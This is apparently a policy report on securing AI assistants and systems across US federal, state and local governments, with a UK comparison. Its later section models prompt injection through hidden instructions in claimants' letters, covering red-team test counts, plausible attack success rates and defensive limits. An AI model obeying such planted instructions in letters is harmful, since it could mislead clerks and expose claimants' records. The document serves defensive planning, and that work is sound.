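Three days before NSPM-11, the president signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* explains that the order came after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown that a model could find and exploit software flaws far faster than people. The order covers civilian agencies and promises help to states and localities.

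| Task | Due in 2026 | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Directives or guidance to strengthen civilian agencies' defences | 2 July | A patching directive on 10 June |
| A clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and their repair | 2 July | Gold Eagle, launched on 14 July |
| Access to security tools for state and local authorities | 2 July | Unclear |
| A voluntary framework for government testing of powerful models | 1 August | Kept secret |

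BOD 26-04, the directive that CISA (2026) issued on 10 June, is about patching, although Federal News Network's *CISA close to issuing new cyber AI directive* (2026) had expected one on securing large language models. The directive tells agencies to fix a flaw sooner if outsiders can reach the machine, if attackers already exploit the flaw or can automate an attack on it, or if the flaw would give them a lot of control. Patching in this way protects the server that computes a fraud score, but it does not protect the score itself.

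The directive binds only federal civilian agencies, though CISA suggests that others follow it too. It does not apply directly to contractors, but CISA told agencies to review their contracts with those that run agency systems, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. FedRAMP (2026) made matching rules mandatory by 7 December. A town that uses the same cloud service as a federal agency may benefit without doing anything, unless the vendor runs a separate version for federal customers.

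There is little public evidence that the promised tools reached states and towns. In June, CISA's acting director talked about giving "federal governmentwide partners" access to an AI platform. The White House's announcement of Gold Eagle (2026) mentions defenders in the federal government and the private sector, but not state or local ones. Two weeks after the launch, K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) found no published guidance on how companies could take part. The law firm also warned that the main legal protections for sharing information about flaws were due to expire on 30 September, so a county that wants to report one should check whether they still apply.

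CISA is the federal body that states and towns know best, and its role looks uncertain. Three unnamed people told Reuters in July that it was using Mythos to search government code for flaws, and two said it had found many. But in October, Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA was absent from the government's latest AI security project. The testing framework is also closed to outsiders. De Mooy (2026) criticises the lack of published criteria in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. Without those criteria, a state buyer cannot use the results.

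Even full delivery would not solve the problem for a small office. Tonya Ugoretz, a former FBI official now at PwC, told Federal News Network that the clearinghouse could become less effective if it floods organisations with findings they lack the staff to act on.

### More assistants, less federal help

States adopted assistants while this support was shrinking. A 2025 survey by the National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO) found that staff used generative AI daily in most states. It does not show how many employees use the tools or how well states secure those tools.

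For years, federal money gave states and localities free membership of the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), the Center for Internet Security's threat-sharing network. MS-ISAC began moving to paid membership in June 2025, and CISA let its agreement with the Center for Internet Security end on 30 September (CISA, 2025). CISA described the ending as planned and offered grants, free tools and expertise instead. StateScoop has since listed the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program among the cancelled federal funding and programmes that states are struggling to replace.

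Replacing a federal security service can cost a small town far more per resident than it costs a state. The Los Angeles Times' *40 days to midterms, election officials say new U.S. cyber plan comes too late* (2026) reports that the administration cut about 1,000 CISA employees and that several secretaries of state said penetration tests and live exercises were unavailable before the 2026 midterms. The officials it names are Democrats, and the Department of Homeland Security maintains that its support was consistent. Minnesota expected to spend about $250,000 on private testers, or roughly 4 cents per resident. If a town of 20,000 found a test for a tenth of that price, it would pay $1.25 per resident, about 30 times as much.

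Anthropic invited states and other public bodies to apply for $100,000 in credits, with places for 100 members (GovTech's *Anthropic Offers States $100K in Credits to Test Mythos* (2026)). StateScoop reports that this programme is separate from the restricted one that gives access to Mythos, despite GovTech's headline. The United States has roughly 90,000 local governments, counting school and water districts, so 100 places would cover about one in 900 even if they all went to local governments.

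In September the Center for Internet Security began a pilot in which state and local bodies use OpenAI's technology to find flaws, confirm them and decide which to fix first. The teams it is meant for often have few staff and little money, according to StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* (2026). Both schemes look for weaknesses in ordinary systems, and both introduce public bodies to products the companies sell.

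Security work for states and localities is likely to grow. Quinlan (2026) reports in *AI is supercharging vulnerability discovery* that experts advise them to treat outages as a "new normal" because AI is finding flaws faster.

### How an attack on one level reaches another

An attacker can get into a state database through the least careful office that can search it. Suppose 500 towns have logins to a state benefits database, and each has a 2 per cent chance per year that an attacker takes over its account. If the chances are independent, the state has a 99.996 per cent chance of at least one takeover that year. It should therefore design the database on the assumption that an attacker already controls one town's account. It could limit each town to its own residents and to 50 searches a day, and return only a yes or no when the clerk doesn't need the record. These limits matter more once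 a town connects an AI assistant to the database, because the assistant can run searches all night.

Poisoned data can also pass from local government to the state. If a state retrains its fraud-scoring model on town clerks' decisions, a wrong decision that a clerk makes because of a false summary becomes training data for that model.

When towns share a vendor, their systems tend to fail at the same time. In the earlier example, if each of the 1,000 towns has an independent 20 per cent chance of a successful attack each year, between about 175 and 225 of them suffer one in most years, and the total cost stays near $60 million. If all 1,000 use one vendor, and the only risk is a 20 per cent chance each year that someone compromises it, the average annual cost is still $60 million. But the losses all fall in one year out of five, on average, when the attack costs $300 million and every town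 calls for help in the same week.

In August 2019, ransomware hit more than 20 local governments in Texas at once through an IT company that served them. The state sent teams to help, which few of the towns could have provided themselves.

All of a vendor's customers can also lose service without an attack. In 2026 an export control order led to a nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's most advanced models. The White House had demanded that the company stop foreigners from using one of them, but the shutdown was global. An office whose assistant ran on only one of those models would have needed a fallback throughout.

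When states run programmes with federal money, they help pay to prevent losses that can fall mainly on the federal government. In the national food assistance programme, the federal government has traditionally paid for the benefits, while states decide the claims and share the running costs. A state that spends $1 million on better checks may mainly save federal money. The state therefore has more reason to use a cheap fraud score than to test one, so the federal government should pay for much of the testing or make it a condition of the funds.

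### How the United Kingdom divides the work

In the United Kingdom, central government does more of this work. The Department for Work and Pensions pays the main working-age benefit, Universal Credit, in England, Scotland and Wales. Local councils still handle some housing benefit and their own council tax discounts. The department also scores housing benefit claims for the risk of error and sends cases to councils for review, so a mistake in one national model can create work for councils across the country.

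The National Cyber Security Centre gives councils free services, such as one that blocks known malicious web addresses. A small English council can therefore get free protection that an American town may have to buy or obtain through its state.

Central services did not prevent an attack on Hackney, a London borough with more than ten times as many residents as the town of 20,000. In October 2020, criminals encrypted the council's systems, disrupting benefit payments and other services for many months. The data protection regulator later criticised the council for leaving an insecure password on a dormant account, which was enough to let the attackers in.

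Central government is short of skills too. The National Audit Office reported in January 2025 that one in three of its cybersecurity posts was vacant or filled by temporary staff, and that 58 critical systems assessed in 2024 had significant gaps. A unitary state can give everyone the same service more easily than a federal one can, but it still needs staff to run it.

### One assistant, three governments

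Suppose a national agency, a state and a town of 20,000 people all buy the same assistant, which summarises claimants' letters and drafts replies. The national agency receives 20,000 letters a day and the state 2,000. The town runs a small emergency rent fund that gets 40 letters a month, and two clerks handle them.

The table shows how many successful attacks each body could expect if one letter in 10,000 contained hidden instructions. Each figure uses the highest success rate that would still be plausible if every attack in that body's tests failed.

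| | National agency | State | Town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters a year | 5 million | 500,000 | 480 |
| Hostile letters a year | 500 | 50 | One in about 21 years |
| Clean tests | 3,000 | 300 | 10 |
| Highest plausible success rate | 0.1% | 1% | 26% |
| Successful attacks at that rate | One every two years | One every two years | One in about 80 years |

The town can have fewer successful attacks than the others without running 3,000 tests. But someone who targets the town could send ten hostile letters in a week, and ten tests without a successful attack would be weak evidence of how the assistant would handle them. The town therefore has to rely on limits that work even when the model follows the attacker's instructions.

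| | National agency | State | Town |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the assistant can read | One claimant's file, if the caseworker may open it | The same, with yes-or-no answers from federal databases | The letter on the clerk's screen |
| What it can do | Draft replies and send fixed acknowledgements | Draft replies | Draft replies |
| Testing | Its own red team, after every model change | 300 test letters each month, outside attackers once a year | The state's results, plus ten letters after a change |
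| Updates | 80 caseworkers try each new version first | The old version stays until the test letters pass | New features stay off until the state approves them |
| Monitoring | Staff on duty day and night | Automatic alerts to an officer on call | Clerks compare each draft with the letter |
| Fallback | A second vendor and a practised manual process | A practised manual process | Standard letters |

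All three also need multi-factor authentication, timely updates, a ban on using their data for training, and a named person who can switch the assistant off. In every column, the assistant cannot open links or load outside images.

The national agency needs the most safeguards because one flaw could affect millions of people and attackers have the most to gain from finding it. It also has to watch for corrupt employees and tampering by suppliers, so it should keep the logs where neither the assistant's administrators nor the vendor can change them. The state agency can do without the second vendor if its staff have shown they can work without the assistant for a month, but it must keep the limits on federal data because after a breach it could lose access to the databases it needs to pay anyone.

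The town does not need a red team, a monitoring centre or its own fraud score. A clerk can read all 40 letters that arrive each month in ten hours, at 15 minutes each, and the job already requires reading them. An attacker who gets past the model can then do little more than mislead a clerk who has the original letter. The full set of measures might take two days to put in place and an hour a month to maintain.

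That set of protections is adequate only while the assistant is not connected to the state's database. Once it is connected, the town has access to other people's records and needs the state's protections for that connection. If the state cannot supply them, the clerk should look up the record by hand.

The town should also consider whether the assistant is worth using. If a reply takes 20 minutes to write and the assistant halves that, the town saves less than seven hours a month. Better standard letters might save most of that time without machine learning.

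### What to run centrally and what to keep local

Much of the cost of securing an assistant is the same for one customer as for a thousand. Testing a product, negotiating its contract and tracking its reported flaws are therefore good tasks for a state or national service. If 500 towns each spent $25,000 testing the same assistant, the total would be $12.5 million. A state could test it thoroughly for $500,000 and publish the settings it tested. The towns would still have to use those settings, because test results for an assistant that can only draft emails are a poor guide to the risks of one that can send them.

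Joint purchasing can work without a central authority. The city of San José started the GovAI Coalition in 2023, and hundreds of public bodies have joined. It publishes model policies, standard contract terms and a fact sheet where vendors describe how their systems work and how they tested them. A large vendor can ignore one town's questions more easily than it can refuse a form that hundreds of customers use. But vendors fill in the fact sheet themselves, so someone still has to check their claims.

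Centralising also creates risks. An error in a national score affects every area that uses it, and a central team may not know that a factory has closed or that half a village shares a surname. A breach of a shared service exposes every member. Funding for the service can also end, as happened with MS-ISAC, and a town that has given up its own technician cannot quickly hire another.

Shared testing, contracts and incident teams still seem worth these risks for most small bodies, because few could pay for any of them alone. Decisions about individual claims are better left to people who can call the applicant. Each body should also be able to switch the system off itself and work without it, and should practise both at least once a year. The central service should release updates to a few towns before the rest, and give at least a year's notice before it starts charging or closes.
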